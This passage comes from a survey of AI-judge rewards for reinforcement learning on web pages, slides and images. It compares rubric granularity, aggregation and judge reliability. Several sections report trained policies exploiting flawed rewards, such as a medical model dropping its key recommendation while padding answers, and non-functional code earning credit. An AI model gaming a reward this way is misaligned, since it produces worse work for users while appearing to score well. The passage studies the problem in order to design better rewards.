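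AesCoder uses GRPO with eight attempts per request, and reinforcement learning took about a week on eight MI300 processors. The researchers tested the results on OpenDesign, their own benchmark of 840 web page requests. (How well OpenDesign matches human votes is a matter for a later section.)

| Model | Screenshot score (of 100) | Successful interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 73.3 | 0.67 |
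| After supervised fine-tuning | 78.1 | 0.62 |
| AesCoder-4B | 81.9 | 1.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.1 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 81.0 | 1.37 |

Over half of the gain in the screenshot score came from supervised fine-tuning, before the model received any reward. Only reinforcement learning improved interaction, even though interaction had a small weight in the reward. OpenDesign uses the same screenshot judge and GUI agent as the training reward, so AesCoder-4B's narrow lead over GPT-5 in screenshot scores is weak evidence that it designs better pages.

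### WebGen-R1: structural checks first

Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebGen-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write multi-page websites. They rejected using a GUI agent during training as too slow, expensive and unreliable. Their reward depends instead on a sequence of gates.

The policy fills in a fixed React template, which already contains the build settings and the basic structure. A static check confirms that the required files and commands are present and correctly formed. Sites that pass go through installation and a build, and a browser then takes a screenshot of each page and records any errors. A site that fails the static check or the build gets a reward of 0, and the visual judge never sees it. For the rest:

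reward = visual score + 0.1 × no errors + 0.1 × reasoning format

GPT-4o receives the screenshots and the request, and gives a visual score from 0 to 5 based on whether the pages render correctly, suit their purpose, and have a balanced and modern design. The "no errors" term is 1 if the logs contain no errors and 0 otherwise. The last term is 1 if the policy encloses its planning in the required tags.

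At first, the gates account for most of the differences in reward. Suppose 13 of a group of 16 attempts fail and the other three sites each get a reward of 3. Those three each get an advantage of 2.08, however plain they are, so the policy mainly learns to produce sites that render. Once nearly all of them do, differences in the visual score matter most. Whether a site's features work has little direct influence at either stage, because an error-free log adds at most 0.1 to a reward that can reach 5.2, and a booking button with no code behind it produces no error.

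The results on WebGen-Bench, a set of 101 website requests with 647 prepared tests, fit this description.

| Model | Sites that render | Functional success | Visual score (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, untrained | 30.6% | 1.6% | 2.73 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 30.7% | 20.1% | 3.24 |
| WebGen-R1 | 95.9% | 29.2% | 3.94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 57.7% | 3.90 |

Reinforcement learning tripled the share of sites that rendered, but without the fine-tuning that came before it, the share fell to 26.8%. Functional success rose much less, by nine points. WebGen-R1 got a slightly higher visual score than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose functional success rate was nearly twice as high. A judge that saw only the screenshots would therefore have chosen the model whose sites worked less often.

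GPT-4o supplied the visual scores in both training and testing, and it also ran the GUI agent for the functional tests. To check the reward, Jiang and colleagues asked three front-end developers to rate 101 sites for function and appearance. The developers' ratings correlated with the reward at 0.76, where 1 would be perfect. This is evidence that the judge can tell good sites from bad across a benchmark. It is weaker evidence that the judge can rank several attempts at one request, as GRPO requires, because the benchmark has 101 requests and the 101 rated sites probably include only one attempt at each.

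### ReLook: only better revisions count

In *ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the policy writes a page during training and can ask for feedback, then revise it. A browser takes three full-page screenshots, one when the page has loaded and two at one-second intervals after that, so that the judge can see animation. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives the request, the code and the screenshots, and returns a score and written advice.

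If any of the three screenshots is invalid, the reward is zero. Otherwise, it is:

reward = visual score × length factor

The visual score averages the judge's scores over the rounds of revision. The length factor is 1 for outputs below 12,000 tokens (word fragments) and falls linearly to 0 at 14,000, so a 13,000-token output loses half its reward. The penalty discourages padding and repetition. The share of pages that rendered rose from about 40% to about 80% during training.

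Revisions often made pages worse, even when the feedback was good. The researchers first penalized revisions that lowered the score, but the policy then requested feedback less often. They replaced the penalty with a rule that accepts a revision only if it scores higher than every earlier version. The policy gets up to ten tries per round, and if none succeeds, the best version so far remains in place.

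Under this rule, any higher score counts as an improvement, however small, and the judge scores each page only once. If ten revisions were just as good as the original and scores differed only by chance, there would be a 10 in 11 chance that at least one scored higher than the original. Some of the accepted revisions therefore probably scored higher only by luck.

The main test was a 300-task sample of ArtifactsBench, a benchmark of interactive pages and graphics. Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.6 out of 100 before training and 24.9 after training with the visual reward alone. Adding the zero-reward rule raised this to 25.8, and accepting only better revisions raised it to 27.9. For the 27.9 score, the model also received advice from the judge during the test. When it revised its pages without that advice, it scored 25.4, only half a point above training with the visual reward alone, but took 18 seconds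 per request instead of 123.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored these tests and had no part in training, which makes the results more convincing than AesCoder's or WebGen-R1's. ReLook also reports two tests that used no AI judge. In the first, a set of HTML tasks with software tests, the untrained model passed 65.0%, the model trained with the visual reward alone passed 63.3%, and the full method passed 67.5%. Training on appearance alone made this model's pages slightly less functional, though a Llama model improved at both stages. In the second, five people compared pages from the trained and untrained models on 100 tasks. The majority preferred the trained model's page on 50 tasks and the untrained model's on 20, with no difference on the other 30.

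Training used 64 processors, half of them for the judge. It ran for up to 40 steps, each taking 80 minutes.

### Slides

Slides also need rendering, though they have no buttons to test. *CogEvol* (2026) describes a family of models that make teaching materials, including slides. The policy writes each slide as a structured list of elements with their positions and sizes, and a program renders it. The reward weights a visual judge's score for the rendered slide at 0.6 and geometric rules at 0.4.

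Before the CogEvol team trained it, the larger model scored 91.7 out of 100 for slide content but only 41.5 for layout. Supervised fine-tuning brought its overall score to 79.5, and training with the slide reward raised it to 84.8. Later training on interactive pages lowered it slightly, to 83.7. The company measured these scores with its own test set and AI judge.

*CogEvol* also shows that a gate can easily reject good work. While preparing training examples, the team checked 120 slides against a strict format and rejected 28. Correcting small formatting deviations recovered 26 of them. A similar check on interactive pages recognised only controls with slider-style names, so it rejected valid pages that used menus or checkboxes. Fixing that check restored 4,412 examples.

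A reward doesn't need an AI judge. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) uses the plain average of five measurements on the rendered slide: proportions, white space, overlapping elements, visual balance and font readability. These give the same score for the same slide every time, and a developer can see exactly what they reward. They don't measure whether a chart supports the slide's argument.

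### Images

An image generator's output is already a picture, so the judge sees what the user sees. *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write a rubric for each request. It queries the model several times, shuffling the order of the aspects to consider, and then has it choose the ten most important criteria, such as the number of objects, their colours and positions, and any text in the image. The same model marks each criterion yes or no, and the reward is the share of criteria marked yes.

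The policy makes 16 images per prompt, and GRPO trains on four of them, some chosen for their high rewards and the rest at random. This raised a 3.8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.762 to 0.847 on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether images contain what the prompt asked for. With the best of six other rewards, a standard measure of how well an image matches its caption, the score reached 0.809. Training on four images without the selection step still gave 0.835, so most of the gain came from the rubric reward.

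The results also depended on how well the judge could read the images. The larger model's accuracy at drawing the right number of objects rose from 0.456 to 0.613, but that of a model with 0.5 billion parameters stayed at about 0.25. Feng and colleagues attribute the smaller model's lack of improvement to its poor images, in which o4-mini miscounted tangled bicycles and overlapping zebras.

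## How finely should quality be divided into criteria?

A judge can give the dental clinic's page one overall score, or score it on a few broad dimensions, such as layout and legibility. AesCoder's screenshot judge uses three dimensions, and Anthropic has graded designs on four. For a finer breakdown, the judge can answer dozens of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the page gives Saturday opening hours.

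Researchers use "fine-grained" to mean that a rubric has more criteria, that each criterion is more specific, or that the judge looks at a smaller piece of the work at a time. Shan and Shao distinguish splitting a goal into checklist items from judging a shorter stretch of text. Experiments on granularity often change more than one of the three at once.

### What finer criteria add

Judges agree more often on specific criteria than on vague ones. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges' verdicts with Claude Sonnet 4's. Agreement (kappa) averaged 0.72 on criteria that stated what to look for, such as hydrogen bonding as the reason water expands when it freezes, and 0.61 on criteria that left this to the judge, such as a "scientifically accurate explanation". The gap appeared with all four judges, but its size is uncertain because only 59 of the 5,386 cases were of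 the vaguer kind.

Finer criteria also produce fewer ties. If the judge gives each page a single yes or no, all the pages in a group can easily get the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. In one experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a medical model trained on a single yes-or-no item, and in about two thirds of its groups of eight answers, all eight earned the same reward. Ten equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allow eleven different rewards, but so does an overall score from 0 to 10, so avoiding ties doesn't strictly require a long list.

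In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) compared four levels of detail on medical questions from HealthBench. Judges of several sizes from the Qwen family had to score a good answer above a bad one. They worked under one of these conditions:

- no rubric, only an overall score
- five fixed axes: accuracy, communication quality, completeness, context awareness and instruction following
- 37 narrower criteria, called clusters, each shared by many questions
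- criteria that physicians wrote for the particular question

The question-specific criteria consistently gave the highest accuracy, and the shared clusters also beat using no rubric. Judges using the coarser criteria often passed both answers, which produced many ties.

The way the researchers made the bad answers probably favoured specific criteria. Physicians wrote the good answers, while a language model wrote the bad ones by following criteria from other, randomly chosen questions. A bad answer about a child's fever might therefore address the concerns of someone with back pain. It would clearly fail criteria written for the fever question but could still score well on communication quality. During GRPO training, all the attempts respond to the same request, so they differ more subtly and specific criteria may help less.

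Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter shopping assistant with different sets of criteria, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated its helpfulness on 200 conversations. The assistant scored 55.1 after training on mechanical checks alone, 58.7 with criteria shared by all queries, 67.6 with criteria specific to each query, and 67.8 with both kinds of criteria. The query-specific criteria alone also led the assistant to repeat recommendations and invent product IDs, and adding the shared criteria largely fixed this.

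### What a long checklist misses

Each check covers one property, but some qualities depend on the page as a whole. The clinic page could pass separate checks for a prominent button, a bold headline, a large hippo and bright colours, even if together they make it hard to know where to look. Narrow checks are also easy to apply too literally. For example, a page with a tiny photograph of the treatment room at the bottom would meet a criterion that requires such a photograph.

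Long lists also take more computation to grade. If a judge checks 32 criteria one at a time on eight attempts, a single request takes 256 judgements, compared with eight for an overall score. For a web page, each judgement may include several screenshots. Asking for all the verdicts in one call takes less computation, but the answer on one criterion may influence the next, so Zhang and colleagues grade each one separately.

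Writing the criteria is also harder. Dhole and Agichtein found that criteria from an off-the-shelf model poorly matched those written by physicians. The model did better when first given physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions.

### Why more verdicts do not average away a shared error

Averaging many verdicts might seem to cancel the judge's mistakes, but this works only if the mistakes are independent. Suppose the error in each verdict has variance s², and the errors in any two verdicts have correlation r. The variance of the mean of k verdicts is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by k². There are k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of rs², so:

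error variance of the mean = [ks² + k(k − 1)rs²] ÷ k² = s²[1/k + (1 − 1/k)r]

| Number of verdicts | Independent errors (r = 0) | Correlated errors (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00s² | 1.00s² |
| 5 | 0.20s² | 0.44s² |
| 20 | 0.05s² | 0.335s² |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30s² |

At a correlation of 0.3, chosen only for illustration, going from five criteria to twenty quadruples the number of verdicts but reduces the error variance by only 24%. Twenty verdicts then give about the same error variance as three independent ones, and adding more criteria can't bring it below 0.3s².

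Judges' errors do lean in one direction. When Zhang and colleagues had people check 100 verdicts, they found that DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 and wrongly failed none, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 13. These counts don't give a value for r because they don't show how many errors were on the same answer.

Under GRPO, leniency does no harm if it applies equally to every page in a group. The harmful errors are those that affect one page on many criteria at once. If beautiful photographs lead a judge to pass a page on spacing, hierarchy and originality as well, adding a criterion for "professional finish" will probably repeat the mistake, while using a program to measure contrast would not. An extra criterion is therefore most useful when it covers something the rubric missed or draws on different evidence.

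### Judging a piece or the whole

Another way to judge finely is to judge a smaller part of the work at a time. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on research agents, AI systems that search for evidence and write a report. An editing model put one fault into one step of an agent's reasoning or one passage of its report, and left the rest unchanged. Two annotators confirmed that the fault was present in the edited version and absent from the original. The judge succeeded only if it scored the original higher, so a tie counted as a failure.

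Judges scored either the whole work or individual steps and passages, both with a rubric and with a single overall score. The table gives the percentage of faults that three of the judges detected.

| Judge and material | Whole, no rubric | Whole, rubric | Piece, no rubric | Piece, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 22.9 | 37.1 | 56.4 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.4, report | 32.0 | 38.0 | 34.8 | 55.3 |
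| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 25.0 | 24.1 | 55.7 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, report | 12.5 | 32.5 | 23.2 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.3 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, report | 14.5 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 45.5 |

Judging the work one piece at a time was better in every comparison, often by more than 20 points. But each fault in the test was confined to one place, which favors this method. Even so, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at detecting some faults, including shallow reflection and drifting off topic, when they saw the whole work. These faults may not be obvious in any single passage.

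The rubric's effect was less consistent. It helped every judge on reports, but on reasoning steps it lowered Qwen3-32B's detection rate from 34.3% to 21.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rubric made the task too demanding for weaker judges, which had to follow a long record, tell similar dimensions apart and keep several scores consistent.

Judging the clinic page in pieces would mean showing the judge one part of the screenshot at a time. The judge would probably catch more overlapping labels and misaligned boxes, but could not see that the top of the page looks playful while the bottom looks bureaucratic.

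### Does the best granularity depend on the judge?

Shan and Shao write that smaller judges may need more precise rubrics, while coarser rubrics can be enough for larger judges. They attribute this claim to *EvoLM*, by Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), but that study varied judge size and rubric length in separate experiments.

In *EvoLM*, one 8-billion-parameter model alternates between answering questions and writing rubrics, which a separate, fixed judge applies. A rubric earns a high reward if the judge, using it, scores the model's current answers well above those from earlier in training. The researchers repeated the training with judges of six sizes and measured how accurately each judge picked the better response using the learned rubrics, and how well the trained model did on twelve benchmarks.

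| Judge's parameters | Judge's accuracy | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 22.1% | 67.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 46.0% | 69.3% |
| 4 billion | 61.6% | 66.5% |
| 8 billion | 59.5% | 67.1% |
| 14 billion | 67.6% | 69.0% |
| 32 billion | 66.5% | 67.7% |

Larger judges were mostly more accurate, yet training with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge produced the best model. Li and colleagues offer "one possible explanation": larger judges can handle vague criteria, so the rubric writer doesn't need to make them as precise. This claim about granularity is a reasonable hypothesis, but they did not test it, and the pattern is weak. The trained model's average doesn't rise or fall steadily with the size of the judge, and two coding benchmarks account for about 2.0 of the 2.8 points between the best and worst results.

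*EvoLM* compares rubric lengths more directly. With a prompt that asked for 5 to 10 criteria, the rubrics grew during training to about 11 short criteria. With the main prompt, which asked for 2 to 5, they stayed at about three criteria, but the average criterion grew from 59 to 112 characters. In a matched test, the main prompt led to a better model (69.5% compared with 67.6%). The main prompt also allowed a heavily weighted "dealbreaker" criterion, so the number of criteria may not explain the difference.

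The short rubrics were specific. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the rubric eventually put 80% of its weight on whether the answer was 144, which a small judge can check without doing the mathematics. For an article with three required sections, the rubric went from four broad labels to six checks, and then to three long criteria that kept the details. Specificity seems to have mattered more than the number of criteria. That would also explain why Zhang and colleagues, who write highly specific criteria, could replace their 235-billion-parameter training judge with a 32-billion-parameter one and get a policy of almost the same quality.

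### Keeping the criteria and changing what counts as one item

The number of criteria a judge reads can differ from the number of items that earn reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* separates the two in its medical experiments, where a weighted sum let minor points make up for a wrong decision about care.

The researchers first measured this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore score higher if it dropped its most important advice and added a medical term.

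Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. One training question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four groups: recognising an emergency, explaining the possible causes, describing the likely tests, and communicating clearly. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group's description also ends with a failure clause, such as one that fails the answer if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

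Suppose a group of criteria earns its weight only when all of them are met. If criteria are met independently, improving one raises the expected reward in proportion to the chance that the answer meets the rest of the group. When that chance is 10%, meeting the criterion adds, on average, a tenth of the group's weight. Meeting an easy criterion therefore adds little reward in a group that the model usually fails, but much more if it is the only criterion still unmet.

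When criteria are grouped, a page can't make up for a missing criterion with others in the same group, but it can still do so with another group. Suppose the rubric for the four clinic pages groups the visible booking button (weight 4) with the address and opening hours (3), and the consistent illustrations (2) with the headline that mentions children (1). Page A completes the booking group and earns 0.7. Page C has no visible button but completes the style group, so its reward falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Pages B and D complete neither group and earn nothing, although B has the button. C's advantage is now 0.17, so training slightly reinforces a page without a visible booking button.

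The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with several versions of the reward, then scored it on the physicians' criteria for the main decision and on the detailed criteria.

| Training reward | Main decision | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
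| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Shorter answers and heavier weights on critical criteria barely changed the main-decision score. Every version that stopped scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores raised it by about 9 to 11 points. The gain does not seem to come from the all-or-nothing rule, because partial credit worked about as well, as did asking the judge to read the original list and give one score. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, scoring 29.5 with the weighted sum, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 when the judge gave one score for the whole list.

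Grouping reduced the damage but did not prevent it. ProRubric's main-decision score was still 17 points below the untrained model's, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The researchers attribute this to the sum across groups, which still rewards extra material. Two judge models that compared answers without a rubric gave different results. Excluding ties, GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's answer over ProRubric's in 80% of comparisons, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 33%.

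The effect of aggregation also depends on the subject. On four general measures of whether an answer suits the request, the weighted sum lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. ProRubric did better in all four subjects, with changes of −15.6, −3.7, −0.3 and +24.3, respectively. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered only about 3 points, while ProRubric, which also rewrites them, recovered 7.5.

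### What may differ for designs

All of these experiments used text, including the training comparisons between a sum, groups and a single score. WebDevJudge, a benchmark of judges covered in the next section, tested a tree-shaped rubric on web pages, but it was not one of those training comparisons.

The parts of a design depend on one another more than the points in a medical answer do. Adding a correct warning to a medical answer usually doesn't make its other advice wrong. On the clinic page, enlarging the hippo makes the booking button less prominent, and a second typeface can spoil the headline. Separate verdicts on the hippo, the button and the headline may all be correct while the page gets worse, because the fault is in how they fit together. A criterion can cover this, for example "the booking button is the first thing the eye reaches", but the judge then has to look at the whole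 screen.

Functions depend on one another in a simpler way. A booking button is useful only if a parent can see it, it opens the form and the form accepts a date. If these were scored separately, a page that failed one of them would get two thirds of the credit even though nobody could book, so they are good candidates for a group that earns credit only when all three work. For appearance, the medical results suggest giving the judge a detailed list but asking for one score. The judge could then weigh the hippo against the button, but a developer would no longer see which of the two lowered the score.

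## How consistent are AI judges of rendered pages?

If a judge ranks two pages in the wrong order, or changes its verdict on a second reading, GRPO trains the policy on the judge's mistakes. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often judges make such mistakes. It compared AI judges' verdicts on 654 pairs of web pages with labels from people who had used both pages. For each pair, two models each built a page for the same request.

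The pairs came from WebDev Arena, a public website where users try pages built by two models and vote for one. Li and colleagues dropped pages that failed to load and requests that involved little interaction. The benchmark therefore has many games, tools and apps, and few pages as simple as the dental clinic's.

### Getting people to agree

The original votes were too inconsistent to serve as labels. When two annotators judged 100 of the pairs again, they agreed with each other on 65% and with the voters on 53%. Most of the disagreement was about ties, and with ties left out, the rates rose to 91.3% and 77.4%.

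The researchers then gave the annotators a rubric tree for each request. A rubric tree splits broad goals into smaller ones until each end point, or leaf, is a yes-or-no check. Its three main branches cover the page's purpose, visible elements and behaviour. For a book review site, the visible-elements branch might lead to the review form and then to its rating field. Writing a tree by hand took about 20 minutes, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of them. Its trees averaged 30 leaves.

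On a sample of 50 pairs, agreement rose to 92% with trees that people wrote and 90% with trees that the model wrote. When ties were excluded, agreement rose only from 91.3% to about 95%, so the trees mainly helped the annotators agree on when two pages were equally good.

Two of the paper's authors, both with software backgrounds, assigned the labels. Their guidelines ranked working features above appearance unless the request focused on design. Their high agreement shows that they applied the same standard, but designers or users might apply a different one.

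### Single scores, pairs and rubrics

GPT-4.1 did best of the 17 AI models tested. When comparing two pages at once, it agreed with the labels on 70.3% of pairs, while people agreed with them on 84.6%. A judge that always picked the more common winner would have scored 42%.

Ties account for much of the gap. On the 545 pairs with a clear winner, GPT-4.1 was right 83.5% of the time. If both figures come from the same verdicts, it labelled only about 5 of the 109 ties correctly. A missed tie is also an error for GRPO, because the policy then learns from a difference that isn't there.

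In single scoring, the judge rates each page separately, and the page with the higher total wins. GPT-4.1's agreement fell to 60.9% with this method. All 17 models did better with pairwise comparison, by 5 to 16 points. Li and colleagues report an average gain of over 8 points, though the figures for individual models average about 10. They suggest that single scoring requires a stable internal standard of quality and that models lack one. The models' agreement with one another supports this. Two models usually gave the same verdict on more than 75% of pairs when they compared pages directly, but on only 50 to 65% when they scored pages separately.

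The researchers also varied the instructions. A judge could name the better page with no criteria, rate pages from 1 to 5 on a fixed list of qualities (a Likert scale), or check the leaves of the rubric tree. The instructions made little difference in pairwise comparison, where GPT-4.1 scored 68.7% with no criteria and 70.3% with Likert scales, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.0% and 70.2%. Rubrics helped much more in single scoring. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on pairs with a clear winner.

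| Judge | Single, Likert | Single, rubric | Pair, Likert | Pair, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 83.5 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o | 63.9 | 74.9 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5 | 75.1 | 78.9 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.7 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.4 | 73.4 | 76.3 | 79.6 |

Across the eight models that Li and colleagues tested in all four ways, rubrics raised the average by about 10 points in single scoring and by less than half a point in pairs. They also removed most of the difference between strong and weak judges in single scoring, where results ranged from 53% to 70% with Likert scales and from 73% to 75% with rubrics. Part of this gain may come from the labels, because the annotators used the same rubric trees to decide difficult cases.

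*Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) found that, on 200 WebDev Arena pairs, a judge that scored several dimensions had 43.3% higher agreement with voters than one that gave a single overall score. A single overall score tends to produce more ties.

For training, pairwise comparison is more accurate than scoring each attempt singly, but it takes more judgements. Scoring eight attempts singly takes eight judgements. Comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Comparing each attempt with one baseline page in both orders, as Rubric-ARM does with text, takes 16.

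### Where the verdicts go wrong

A judge's verdict can depend on which page comes first. Li and colleagues tested this by showing judges each pair in both orders. With no grading criteria, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a consistent verdict on 90% of pairs, DeepSeek-V3 on 84% and GPT-4.1 on 83%. GPT-4.1's inconsistent verdicts nearly always favoured the second page (15.8% of pairs, compared with 0.9% for the first). Telling the judges to ignore the order did not prevent inconsistent verdicts. These were not limited to closely matched pages, since ties were no more common among the affected pairs than wins or losses.

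The judges also relied heavily on code. GPT-4.1 agreed with the labels on 69.6% of pairs when it saw only the code, 60.6% when it saw only screenshots and 70.3% when it saw both. When it scored pages one at a time, it did slightly better without the screenshot. The benchmark probably explains part of this, because one image of the first screen can't show whether a game works, and the annotators ranked function above appearance. The result is therefore compatible with AesCoder's finding that a reward based only on code barely improved how pages looked.

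*WebVR* (2026), a benchmark for recreating web pages from videos, reports that judges given only code could give high scores to pages that rendered blank. The researchers compared the judges with five interface designers on 50 tasks, and every judge agreed with the designers most when it had both the code and a video of the page.

Another common error was rejecting a feature because its wording differed from the rubric's. One rubric in *WebDevJudge* required a row of stars for rating a "Demonstration", and the page had the same row labeled "Presentation". People accepted it, but an AI judge and a GUI agent both rejected it, even though their instructions said to accept equivalent features. A judge could likewise fail the clinic page for having a "Reserve a visit" button if the criterion specifies "Book now".

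Judges that read code and agents that operate the page tend to make opposite errors. Li and colleagues tested both on 502 tasks, such as editing a question or opening a tab, of which 279 worked and 223 didn't. The rates below for broken features are calculated from their reported precision figures.

| Judge | Working features accepted | Broken features accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading code | 90% | 43% | 75.1% |
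| DeepSeek-V3, reading code | 94% | 51% | 73.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, operating the page | 70% | 19% | 75.1% |

A code reader can find the function behind a button but can't run it, so it accepts many features that only look complete. The agent accepts far fewer broken features, but it sometimes gets lost or misses a control and then reports that a working feature fails. This difference doesn't show in the accuracy figures, but it matters in training. Rewards from the code reader give credit for plausible code that does nothing, and rewards from the agent discourage features that the agent finds hard to operate.

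Using the agent for the whole evaluation did not help. A planner turned the rubric tree into tests, the agent carried them out, and a third step combined the results. This reached 60.6% agreement, below the 63.9% of the best model that scored pages one at a time, because errors at each step added up.

### Judges from 2026

The models in *WebDevJudge* date from 2025 or earlier. Later tests use different pages and labels, so their results are not directly comparable with 70.3%.

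*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on 6,858 pairs of pages, using users' votes as labels and excluding ties. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two results. Gemini 3 Flash picked the page users preferred 65.6% of the time from code, 67.6% with a screenshot added, and 69.1% with a record of an agent taking up to 30 actions on each page. GPT-5.6 Luna did no better with the extra evidence. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on 20,160 earlier votes did slightly better than Gemini, at 70.2% with the interaction record.

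These scores look no better than those from 2025, but a single user's vote is hard to predict. The *WebDevJudge* annotators matched such votes on only 77.4% of pairs without ties, so a judge at 69% may be fairly close to the best that people can do.

Chi and colleagues found that interaction gave a larger benefit when the judge had to decide whether a feature worked. They used 412 requirements from games that users had built with AI agents, such as the player being able to stand on platforms. GPT-5.6 Sol identified 63.0% of the broken features from code alone and 71.1% when it could also play the game. It recognised working features over 90% of the time either way. Averaging the rates for broken and working features gives 77.0% with code alone and 81.6% with play added. Newer models still miss many faults when they only read code, and interaction now helps, possibly because the judge also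 has the code and the agents have improved.

Judges agree more often with labels that several people have checked. In *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a third person settled any disagreement between two evaluators, and the judge matched the human verdict on 83.5% of the 726 front-end criteria. *WebCraftBench* (2026) had six annotators review and correct users' votes on 197 pairs of applications. Its automated scores matched the corrected votes on 85.3% of pairs, and on more than 90% of those whose scores differed by at least a quarter of a standard deviation. The judge was therefore less reliable on pages with similar scores, and GRPO has to compare more of these as a policy's attempts converge.

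Agreement rates can also be high when agreement beyond chance is weak. *Omni2Web* (2026) tests models that build websites from audio and video. People graded the same items as its AI judge without seeing the judge's verdicts. Agreement ranged from 69% to 82%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.34 to 0.63. On four of the six measures, the judge also scored the work 9 to 11 points lower than people did.

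People are not perfectly consistent either. In *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), 33 people compared documents that AI models had converted to HTML. Two people judging the same comparison agreed 62.3% of the time, and a person who unknowingly saw the same comparison twice repeated their verdict 73.2% of the time.

### Errors in seeing the page

Some wrong verdicts come from misreading the image. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). In 16% of the wrong answers, the error involved partly hidden or overlapping objects. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes.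 Gemini 4 Carbon classified the same failures and attributed 72% to perception.

A judge needs the same skills to notice that a label overlaps a box, two columns are misaligned, or a cookie banner covers the booking button. The error rates don't transfer to page judging, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong.

More reasoning did little to improve scores on visual questions. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and counted a set as solved only if the model answered every variant correctly on all four tries. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic sets, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual sets. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 90.2% of the visual sets, while Claude Fable 5.2 solved 62.4%. A large judge with a long reasoning budget can therefore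 still be unreliable on simple visual checks. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses.

*Reasoning for Mobile User Experience with Multimodal LLMs* (Mao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested perception on real interfaces with UXBench, a benchmark of 2,000 questions about eight types of defect in screenshots of mobile apps. Each question has two or three options, so guessing would score about 40%. The best general model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 65.5%. It correctly answered 77% of questions about pop-ups with no close button, but only 55% of those about text bubbles that blocked a button. Newer models may do better, but defects like these are obvious to a user who tries to press the button.

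A judge can also see the image correctly and then ignore what it saw. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) separated this from misperception. The researchers took correct answers to questions about images and changed one visual detail in each, such as a colour or a count, while leaving the reasoning plausible. A judge made an error if it failed to rank the original above the altered version. The researchers also asked the judge about the image directly to check whether it could see the detail.

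Qwen2.5-VL-7B made errors in 30.5% of cases. In 14.0% it misperceived the image, and in 16.4% it answered a direct question about the image correctly but still accepted a false description of it. Flex-Judge, a model trained to judge, made the same two kinds of error in 9.4% and 14.1% of cases. Both models are small, and the test used written answers instead of web pages. But a page's code also describes its appearance, in comments and component names. A judge that gives text more weight than the image might accept a button named "high-contrast" in the code even though it is pale grey on white.

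### What makes verdicts more reliable

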